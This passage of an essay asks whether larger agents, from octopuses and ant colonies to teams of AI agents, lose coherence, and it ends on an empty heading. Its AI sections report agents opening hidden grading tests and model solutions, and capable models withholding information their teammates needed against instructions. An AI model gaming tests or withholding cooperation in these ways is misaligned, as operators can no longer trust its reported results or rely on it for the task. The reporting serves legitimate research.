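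Ardesch and colleagues found that the wiring of the left and right hemispheres differs more in larger primate brains, which is consistent with this conjecture. But a shortage of space for long fibres could have the same effect as delay, since the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, also grows more slowly than the cortex as brains get larger. Humans have one square centimetre of corpus callosum for every 211 square centimetres of cortical surface, while the galago has one for every 90.

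Surgery gives a rough test of whether specialised hemispheres have rival goals. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the hemispheres. Some patients then reported that their hands worked against each other, with one hand undoing buttons the other had just fastened. If the hemispheres had independent goals that only this connection kept from conflicting, we would expect the conflict to continue. In most patients it faded within weeks, and they went about their daily lives as one person. The hemispheres still share a body, a history and the deeper parts of the brain, so this tests only partial separation.

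Delay grows with the size of the body as well. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, studied the stretch reflex, the fastest response that a mammal's nerves can make when something disturbs a leg. They added up six delays between the disturbance and the muscle's full response, and found that the total in milliseconds is about

31 × M^0.21

where *M* is the animal's mass in kilograms. This gives about 10 milliseconds for a five-gram shrew and about 180 for a five-tonne elephant. The elephant weighs a million times as much, but its reflex takes only about 18 times as long.

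Large animals also move more slowly, which leaves them more time to respond. At the speed where an animal changes from a trot to a gallop, the reflex takes about 25 percent of the time that the foot is on the ground in a shrew, and about 60 percent in a mammal the size of an elephant. More and Donelan conclude that large size roughly doubles the delay relative to movement.

The remaining delay is still long enough that, by More and Donelan's formula, a mammal heavier than roughly 160 kilograms running at top speed lifts its foot before the reflex reaches full force. The uncertainty around that weight is very large. Animals compensate partly by predicting where their limbs will be and partly through springy legs, which absorb some disturbances without any nerve signal. About 70 percent of the delay arises inside the muscle, so faster nerves would remove less than a third of it.

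The stretch reflex is a case of delegation, since the signal goes to the spinal cord and back without passing through the brain. Octopuses delegate much more. Around two thirds of their roughly 500 million neurons are in the arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's brain and one of its arms, then stimulated the arm. It extended with almost the same movement as an arm in an intact animal. The brain apparently has to send only a general command, and the arm's own neurons control the details of the motion.

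An octopus's arms don't grab one another, even though they have so much local control. Nir Nesher and colleagues reported in 2014 that freshly amputated arms seized many objects but never octopus skin. The amputated arms did grip a skinned octopus arm, so something in the skin seems to prevent the suckers from attaching. This local rule keeps the arms from interfering with one another, so the brain doesn't need to track where all eight are. The brain can also override the arms. Intact octopuses sometimes grasp amputated arms, and in other experiments they have learned to use their eyes to guide an arm through a maze.

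In these nervous systems, size and delay lead to specialisation and local decisions. Nothing suggests that a reflex or an arm keeps pursuing an aim that harms the animal. One reason is that neurons can't leave descendants of their own, so a neuron that benefited itself at the animal's expense would pass nothing on. Other cells can multiply, sometimes at the body's expense.

### How cells became bodies

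Every animal descends from single cells that competed with one another. Biologists estimate that single cells have evolved into multicellular organisms at least 25 separate times. In most cases the cells stayed together after dividing rather than gathering from elsewhere. An animal usually begins life as one fertilised egg, so its cells start with practically the same genes. A skin cell that dies to protect the body helps copies of its genes survive in the animal's eggs or sperm.

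The amoebae of one species of slime mould live separately while food lasts and gather into a single body when they starve. About a fifth of them die forming a stalk that lifts up the rest, which become spores. Because unrelated amoebae can join the same body, a strain can gain by contributing fewer cells to the stalk and more to the spores, and biologists have found strains that do this.

In 2016, Eric Bastiaans, Fons Debets and Duur Aanen tested the importance of shared genes by letting a fungus evolve in two versions, one that could fuse with other individuals and one that couldn't. In the version that could fuse, mutants appeared that did less of the common work and took a larger share of the spores. The total yield of spores fell by about two-thirds on average. Cooperation declined in every line that could fuse but stayed high in the lines that couldn't. The experiment concerns the mixing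 of lineages instead of growth, and suggests that a body's unity depends heavily on whether its parts reproduce through the same offspring.

The cells of a body start with the same genes but mutate as they divide. Cancer begins when one cell acquires a combination of mutations that lets it multiply without the usual restraints. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) describes such cells as going "rogue" and drawing resources from the rest of the body. Tumour cells keep multiplying even where this kills the body. Although a tumour has no intentions, this fits the definition of an independent objective better than anything in a brain does.

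Bodies have several defences against cancer. Damaged cells often stop dividing or destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many of those that don't. Most animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so a tumour normally dies with its host. One exception is a facial cancer that Tasmanian devils spread by biting one another. Its cells have outlived the animal they came from by decades.

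### Whether larger animals get more cancer

If every cell has some chance of turning cancerous, a body with more cells should be more likely to get cancer. *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017) describes a puzzle that the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed in the 1970s. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet their chances of getting cancer don't differ enormously.

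Suppose that 10 percent of mice develop cancer, and that human cells carry the same lifetime risk as mouse cells. A person with 1,000 times as many cells would then have a 0.9^1,000 chance of escaping cancer, which is practically zero. For people to have about the same lifetime risk as mice, each human cell must be about 1,000 times less likely to start a cancer over a life 30 times as long, so its risk per year must be roughly 30,000 times lower.

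*Cancer risk across mammals* (2021) notes that larger people and larger dogs are more likely to develop cancer than smaller ones. Across 191 species of zoo mammal, however, it found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely unrelated to body size. Members of a species have much the same defences against cancer, so larger members, which have more cells, are at greater risk, but defences can differ between species. Elephants, for example, have about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, compared with one in humans, although most of the extra copies are incomplete.

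In 2024 Zachary Compton and colleagues analysed 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found that cancer was more common in larger species. For malignant tumours, this was apparent only after they allowed for the length of gestation, because species with longer pregnancies had less cancer. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) also found more cancer in larger species and concluded that the paradox doesn't exist.

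Compton's group had found the same trend but disagreed with that conclusion. In *Paradoxical indeed* (2025), it replied that Peto had never claimed that size makes no difference. Peto predicted that risk should rise with the total number of cells, and the puzzle is why it rises so much less. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "paradox" means. The answer also depends on the choice of statistical method, so *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025) re-examines the question.

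Butler and colleagues' trend supports the idea that the more parts an agent has, the more opportunities there are for one to turn against the whole. But they also found that birds and mammals evolved better control over cell growth as their sizes changed, which allowed species to become larger without the cancer that their size would otherwise bring. So if cancer limits body size, evolution can raise that limit. Defences against cancer use energy and interfere with other functions, but the largest animals still keep quadrillions of cells working together for decades.

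### Larger colonies and their workers

Carl Anderson and Daniel McShea argued in 2001 that the size of an ant colony has effects similar to those of body size, even though its workers are not physically joined. They expected workers to become more specialised as colonies grow, with each able to do fewer things alone. A more general version of this idea, the size–complexity hypothesis, predicts that larger numbers of cells or insects favour more division of labour.

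A correlation between colony size and specialisation doesn't show which causes the other. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, investigated this using the evolutionary relationships among 794 ant species. They found that larger colonies favoured the later evolution of more castes (types of worker with different bodies, such as large-headed soldiers). The number of queens in a colony and the number of males each queen mated with didn't consistently explain differences in the number of castes.

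The division between workers and queens also becomes sharper as colonies grow. Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants*, found that queens and workers differ more in size in species with larger colonies. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, compared 546 species and reconstructed how workers lost the ability to reproduce. Workers generally first lost some of their capacity for sexual reproduction, then could produce only males, and finally became completely sterile. In some species the workers are 300 times smaller than their queen.

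Larger ant colonies tend to have workers with less scope for independent objectives, which is the opposite of what the argument for a ceiling predicts. A worker that can lay eggs can gain by neglecting the colony's young in favour of its own, while a sterile worker can pass on its genes only by helping its relatives reproduce. As with large companies, though, we see only the colonies that survived.

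### Kinship and policing in colonies

Kinship partly explains why workers help the queen. Male ants, bees and wasps have only one set of chromosomes, so full sisters receive identical genes from their father and share half of those from their mother. *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’* gives the relatedness between sisters as 0.75. A worker's relatedness to her own offspring is only 0.5, so she can pass on more of her genes by helping the queen produce sisters.

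But workers are less closely related to their brothers, and males can come from unfertilised eggs, which workers of many species are able to lay. The table shows how much a worker's relatedness to different males depends on the queen's mating:

| Male offspring of | Queen mated with one male | Queen mated with ten males |
|---|---|---|
| The worker herself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen | 0.25 | 0.25 |
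| Another worker | 0.375 | 0.15 |

In both columns, a worker passes on the most genes by laying her own eggs. But if the queen has mated with ten males, most workers are half-sisters, and each passes on more genes if the colony raises the queen's sons than if it raises another worker's. Workers therefore gain by stopping each other from reproducing. Honeybee queens mate with about a dozen males, and honeybee workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay. Very few workers lay eggs while the queen is alive.

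Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee in 2006. Workers laid fewer eggs in species where the colony destroyed more of the workers' eggs, but they were more likely to lay eggs in colonies of close relatives. Destroying these eggs, known as policing, can therefore keep a colony united even when its members' interests diverge, and it doesn't require a central authority.

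Colonies can also make joint decisions without a central decision-maker. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, a few hundred of its roughly 10,000 bees go out to search. A scout that finds a good hole in a tree returns and dances to indicate the hole's position, and the better the site, the longer she dances. Other scouts inspect the site and may dance for it too. Each scout dances less after every trip, even for an excellent site, so support for poorer sites dies away. Once about 20 or 30 scouts are at one site together, they start preparing the swarm to leave. The queen takes no part in the choice, and no bee has to compare all the sites.

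Absence of conflict can extend much further than joint decisions of this kind. Argentine ants in southern Europe belong to a supercolony that stretches some 6,000 kilometres along the coast, from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. Ants from opposite ends don't fight when researchers put them together. But ants in Italy don't exchange information or make decisions with ants in Spain, so the supercolony is a poor example of a very large agent.

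### When unity moves up a level

Cells and insects that once reproduced independently have many times become parts of larger units. Mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy, also descend from free-living bacteria that entered another cell well over a billion years ago. In the transitions that lasted, the parts mostly reproduce through a shared route, such as an egg or a queen, so they do well only if the whole does. Where their interests still differ, other parts can usually detect and stop the ones that cheat.

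Conflict can persist for a very long time when genes in the same body share only some of their routes to the next generation. Plants generally inherit mitochondria only through seeds, so a mitochondrion in pollen leaves no descendants. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop pollen from forming, which can leave more resources for seeds. Genes in the cell nucleus pass through both pollen and seeds, and in many of these species they have evolved to restore pollen production. The two sets of genes have shared cells since long before plants existed, but they still conflict over pollen, the one route they don't share.

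## Experiments with teams of AI agents

A developer can give every copy of an AI model the same parameters and objective, so the copies don't start out in conflict, unlike the two sets of genes in a plant cell. In these experiments, an *AI agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each running copy, or *instance*, has its own *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Information that one instance finds stays in its own window until it writes it out for the others to read, so a team of instances has to do extra work to coordinate even if all its members have the same objective.

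### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents that had the same computing budget, instructions and tools. The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. There were four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. "Centralised" teams had a coordinating agent that handed out work and checked the results. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated with one another, and "hybrid" teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion.

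The table shows results for five of the six sets of tasks. The last two columns give the relative change in success rate compared with a single agent, so a team that raised the rate from 35 to 63 percent gained about 81 percent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
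| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Results ranged from a gain of 80.8 percent to a loss of 70.0 percent, and averaged a loss of 0.3 percent across all tasks and teams. The loss on software agrees with Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), which reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

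Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why the results differed so much. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news about a merger while another read the companies' official filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work. The financial questions were nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, unlike the Minecraft tasks.

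Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This is partly because an agent that already succeeds 80 percent of the time can improve by a quarter at most, while coordination still uses up part of the budget. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on two of the benchmarks. But decentralised teams helped a little with office work, even though single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time. On the sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands into a computer, centralised teams did 19 percent worse, even though single agents succeeded only 34 percent of the time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

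That caution seems right, because the threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37 percent of the variation in success. A simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 percent, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The estimate behind the threshold also becomes much less certain after accounting for the small number of task sets, which was six. The statistical model is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it picked the best one for 87 percent of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing.

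They report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The difference in wrong answers was much smaller, as single agents failed on about 53 percent of tasks and independent teams on about 63 percent, or 1.2 times as many. The gap between independent and centralised teams still supports central checking, since independent teams had nobody to notice when one agent's mistake went into the final answer. More elaborate coordination brought its own mistakes, such as agents misreading messages or disagreeing about who should do what. These made up 1.8 percent of errors in centralised teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones.

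The study's closest thing to a limit on team size comes from the number of *turns*, or rounds of reasoning and response, that a team needs. Single agents took about seven turns per task. The number of turns rose faster than team size, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little capacity each to reason well. With the average budget of 4,800 tokens, 157 turns would leave about 31 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence. But this limit depends on the budget staying the same as the team grows. In a further test with up to nine agents, the best team size varied with the model and the way the team was arranged, and teams using one of Google's older models did best with seven agents.

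### How messages grow with the team

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, let teams use as many tokens as they needed and recorded how they communicated. They analysed 1,902 runs in which agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote small programs together. In one task, the researchers split the specification of a single function into four parts and divided the parts among the agents, so the team had to piece it together. In another, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps in a chain of calculations and had to make its work fit with that of the neighbouring agents.

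On the divided specification, teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages per run, teams of four 28.5 and teams of eight 71.3. On the chain, the number of messages grew as the number of agents to the power of 1.92, so doubling the team nearly quadrupled the messages. The number of pairs of agents grows at close to the same rate. If this growth continued, a team of a thousand would send around a million messages for a task that two agents could do with six.

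Much of the growth in messages came from agents contacting each other for the first time. In one set of runs with the divided specification, 90 percent of the pairs that ever communicated had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In a repeat with eight agents, this took three fifths of the period. The average number of messages an agent sent to each teammate fell from about three in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight. Overstaffing also added messages. The specification had only four parts, so half the agents in a team of eight had nothing to contribute, and they sent 62 percent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

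To test larger teams without idle members, Destefanis and Aste used a chain of sixteen steps. Messages per run rose from 21.4 in teams of four to 47.0 in teams of eight, then levelled off at 46.8 in teams of sixteen. The larger teams had switched from messaging agents individually to messaging everyone at once. All twenty runs with sixteen agents succeeded.

Counting a broadcast as one message hides some of the work, however, because each of the other agents may have to read it. The last row of this table counts a broadcast once for every agent that receives it:

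| Average per run | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to one named agent | 34.6 | 12.2 |
| Broadcasts to the whole team | 12.3 | 34.0 |
| Total messages received | 121 | 522 |

By this count, doubling the team more than quadrupled the total amount of reading. Broadcasting therefore removes the growth in writing, but each agent still had to read more, with its share rising from about 15 messages to 33. An agent that reads quickly may be able to handle this in a team of sixteen, but at some team size the messages would fill its context window unless something filtered them.

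Shared files are one such filter, since agents can open only those they need. When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight to coordinate through files, the teams wrote 42 percent fewer tokens on the divided specification. On the chain, where agents already passed their work along in files, the same rule increased the tokens written by about 10 percent. Naming one agent as coordinator in its instructions made no reliable difference to success, and messages didn't concentrate around that agent.

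Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, tested agents that sent each other no messages. The agents had to schedule meetings without double-booking anyone. A program scored each part of a shared timetable, the agents proposed repairs to the worst parts, and the program accepted only repairs that improved the score. This method solved 48.5 percent of the problems, compared with 11.1 percent for agents that held a conversation and 1.5 percent for agents organised in a hierarchy. The hierarchy did so badly that its design may have been at fault, especially since centralised teams did so well at financial analysis. Rodriguez's method relies on repairs in one part of the timetable rarely causing problems in distant parts, so it is another way to exploit near-decomposability.

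The numbers in all these studies could change a great deal if the experiments were repeated. Destefanis and Aste ran many of their set-ups twice, with identical instructions and the same model. On the chain the two sets of runs agreed closely, but on the divided specification one set-up produced 31.4 messages per run the first time and 2.0 the second. Teams could organise themselves in many ways on that task, and they didn't always choose the same one.

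### A decision that belonged to nobody

Destefanis and Aste also found a failure that more communication didn't prevent. Teams had to build a program that calculated invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and of four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs. Teams of eight, in which each agent was responsible for one step, failed in all ten.

Every failure concerned rounding. The agent that calculated tax had instructions to pass on the exact figure, and the agent that formatted the invoice had instructions to round everything once at the end. Neither had seen the other's instructions. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and could see how they fitted together. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run and sent more messages than the teams of four, but never agreed on a rule. Each agent did its own step correctly, but the finished program gave wrong totals without an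 error message.

The delivery firm could fail in the same way. Suppose Leeds prints delivery times in British time and a new depot in Paris reads them as French time. Every parcel on the route would be an hour off schedule, even though both managers are loyal and competent.

One particular boundary caused the drop from nine successes with four agents to none with eight. Team size alone doesn't explain the drop, because teams of sixteen, with one step each, succeeded every time on the longer chain. The firm could fix its version of the problem by making one person responsible for times on that route. A growing system does create more boundaries, though, and more chances that one of them has no owner. Eight steps in a row have seven boundaries if every step has a different owner, but only one if two agents own four steps each. If each boundary had a 1 percent chance of hiding such a problem,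 a chain with seven boundaries would fail about 7 percent of the time and a chain with 999 would almost always fail, unless someone tested the whole chain and sent the faults back for repair.

### Why a minimum in tokens isn't a maximum size

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) looked for an equivalent of Brooks's law in teams of one to 32 agents. The agents used the model Kimi K2 to build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Only the number of agents changed, while their roles and instructions stayed the same. For each application, the number of tokens per agent fell at first, was at or very near its lowest point with six to eight agents, and then rose.

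The total number of tokens rose with each increase in team size, so a single agent would have built the online shop with the fewest tokens, even though eight might look like the best team size.

A simple example can produce the same pattern. Suppose designing an application takes 64,000 tokens regardless of the number of agents. Each agent uses another 10,000 tokens on its own work, plus 1,000 per team member to keep up with the team.

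| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 4 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| 8 | 208,000 | 26,000 |
| 16 | 480,000 | 30,000 |
| 32 | 1,408,000 | 44,000 |

The average is lowest at eight agents because they share the fixed design work and the effort of keeping up isn't yet very large. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture the application's quality or how soon it is ready. A low average would be a poor bargain if the application were worse. A customer in a hurry might also pay for the extra tokens if 32 agents finished in a day what eight finished in a week.

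Another of their experiments shows that a team can do much worse on token use and still build much more of what a task requires. They designed a team with a coordinator, specialised roles and limited communication, based on an arrangement that Brooks had recommended. Across five applications, it completed an average of 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an existing system for running teams of agents. It also used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took almost six times as long.

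### Larger teams in practice

AI developers have used teams of agents on bigger jobs than these and have publicly described some of them. These projects were less controlled than the experiments, and companies have a reason to write about the ones that went well. But their accounts can show that a team of a given size is possible.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and assigns parts of it to subagents. On Anthropic's own test, a team using Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2 percent better than a single agent using Opus 4, the stronger of the two models. For example, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

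This comparison was less even than the one Kim and colleagues made. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so the team had nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On a separate test of web research, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from reading more. That still counts in favor of teams if one agent can't use the extra tokens well, for instance because the material doesn't fit in its context window. Bounded computation is then a reason to delegate, as the argument for a ceiling predicts, but the subagents only bring back what the lead agent asked for.

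The agents in Anthropic's early versions coordinated badly. The lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. When it gave subagents a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car industry crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Coordination improved when Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an answer format and clear boundaries. The company still thought teams were a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, including most programming.

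Eight months later, an Anthropic researcher used a team of agents for programming anyway. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) reports that sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The result could compile the Linux operating system, although the agents left one small part of that job to an existing compiler, GCC.

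The team had no coordinator, and the agents didn't send one another messages. An agent claimed a task by placing a text file in a shared folder, and if two tried to claim the same task, the software made the second choose again. The agents used a large collection of automatic tests to find what still needed fixing. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working when they began to compile Linux, which was effectively a single very large test. All sixteen agents ran into the same fault, repaired it and overwrote one another's repairs, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

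Carlini solved this by changing the test, not the agents. He had GCC compile most of the files in Linux, chosen at random, and had the team's compiler compile the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files the team's compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different faults. The sixteen agents had been stuck because the original test gave them no way to divide the problem. Some faults appeared only when the team's compiler compiled both of two particular files, and finding these took an additional technique.

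Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini couldn't fix some of the remaining weaknesses. He attributes this to the limits of the model and doesn't mention team size. He had given earlier versions of Claude the same project, and Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler, but not one that could handle any large real program. The limit the agents reached, whatever its cause, had therefore moved within one generation of models.

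In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic set the largest team, around 950 agents, to search a huge DNA database (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). The agents were surveying a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion groups of related proteins (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*). One agent inspected the DNA directly and noticed an unusual repeating pattern, which led to the discovery of a new type of enzyme system. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction, but the credit is in dispute (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

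A team of 950 is about 60 times as large as the one that wrote the compiler, but the work was much easier to divide. An agent examining one enzyme seldom needs to know what another agent found in a different one. The search is therefore good evidence that hundreds of agents can serve one objective, but weak evidence about whether they could make a decision that depended on what all of them knew.

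Some products now include the kind of central checking that helped in the controlled experiments. R&D World describes Claude Science, a laboratory system that Anthropic released in 2026. It has a coordinating agent, specialised subagents and a reviewer that checks calculations and citations before anyone sees the results.

### Exchanging text

In nearly all of this work, separate instances coordinated by writing text to one another. An agent that has worked through 200,000 tokens and reports its findings in 1,000 leaves out 99.5 percent of the text, and the agent that receives the report can't tell what is missing. Williamson's managers lose information in the same way. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might instead share *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They note that this could change how the work of coordination grows with the size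 of the team. The limits in their study therefore depend partly on how the agents were connected.

Newer models have also overtaken the most capable ones that Kim and colleagues tested, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It isn't obvious whether this favours teams or single agents. On any fixed set of tasks, a better model will more often pass the 45 percent mark by itself and gain less from a team. But people also give better models harder work, and we can't tell from a model that couldn't write a compiler, alone or in a team, how many copies of its successor can usefully write one together. Better models may also coordinate better. A more careful pair of agents might have noticed that their instructions about rounding were two halves of one rule.

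### Whether the agents had goals of their own

Most of the failures so far came from agents that lacked information or duplicated work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested for a different failure, in which agents could help the group but didn't. It placed eight language models in groups where agents lost nothing by sharing information and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible result, while o3-mini, a weaker model, achieved 50 percent.

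To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the communication, which let them separate models that didn't know how to cooperate from models that knew how but didn't. Several capable models withheld information that others needed, although they gained nothing by it. Explicit procedures roughly doubled the performance of the models that had lacked competence, and small rewards for sharing were enough to get the models that had withheld information to share it.

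This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing an independent objective, since the agents harmed the group against their instructions. But the agents may not have had a goal of their own. If they had, they would be expected to gain something from withholding information, and to need more than a small reward to stop. The models might have picked up the habit from text about competitive bargaining, where people who reveal what they have tend to do worse. In either case, growth wasn't the cause, because the tendency came with the model. An agent that withholds information in a group of a hundred would probably do so in a group of three.

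Destefanis and Aste found a different kind of unrequested behaviour. They graded each program with a hidden set of tests, and discovered afterwards that agents had opened the tests in 234 runs and read the model solution in 77. Nobody had told the agents to look for these files or forbidden them to, and they openly reported what they had found. The researchers then ran 244 more trials with harmless decoys in place of the real files. An agent still opened the decoy tests in 80 percent of these trials.

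The agents' task was to write a program that met the specification, and passing the tests was a proxy for that. Looking for the answers helps agents pass the tests without necessarily helping them write such a program. But every agent in these teams was a copy of the same model, and a tendency they all share gives none of them a reason to work against the others. A team like this could be fully united and still not do what its operators wanted.

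## Measurements of coherence inside single AI models

The experiments on teams treated each copy of a model as a single member. But one model might itself pursue inconsistent goals, and a model with more parameters and abilities might do so more often. Researchers have tested this in several ways and reached different answers, mostly because they define coherence differently.

### The hot mess theory

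Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the "hot mess" theory because people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. His reasoning resembles the argument for a complexity ceiling. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal strongly constrains a system, and he expected this constraint to become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex.

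He tested the idea by surveying 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

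Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot experiment. Its coherence rankings rest on only five or six impressions, and the people who made them often disagreed. Their instructions described coherence in three ways: how well one fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does very well on the first because it has only one thing to do. Someone who raises children, plays chess and runs a shop does worse, even if these projects never conflict. Only the third is about parts that work against the whole. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that crows might seem less coherent than sea anemones only because we understand fewer of the things crows do.

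Even if the theory is right, a less coherent agent may achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein treats effective capability as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction the agent applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that applies half of them coherently has 50 effective units, while one with 1,000 that applies a fifth coherently has 200. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

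### Random and consistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace these impressions with a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error in a model's average answer, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from that average. The total error is the bias squared plus the variance, and

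error-incoherence = variance / total error

For example, suppose four forecasting programs each predict a day's deliveries twice, and the correct number is 100 parcels.

| Program | Forecasts | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108, 112 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| B | 90, 114 | 4 | 144 | 148 | 97% |
| C | 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| D | 0, 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

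Program A consistently forecasts too many parcels. Program B is nearly right on average, but its errors are mostly random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing software, and answering questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time they asked it about being disconnected.

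Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. On some questions, certain wrong answers may look plausible only after a long argument. Long attempts at those questions would then end in a wider variety of answers, whichever model made them.

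Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors at every difficulty. Error-incoherence can rise while total error falls if bias falls faster than variance. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger model reduces these to 10 and 20, total error falls by 70 percent but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 67 percent.

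The same pattern appeared when Hägele and colleagues trained very small models, with 47,000 to five million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models came closer to the target, and a larger share of their remaining error was variance. They seemed quicker to learn where to go than to learn to follow a long path there.

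Averaging several answers, known as *ensembling*, made errors more consistent. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance start out equal, averaging 32 answers lowers error-incoherence from 50 percent to about 3 percent. So a system of 32 copies can behave more consistently than one copy, even though it is larger. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again. But the copies could sometimes vote before each action.

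### Objections to the measurement

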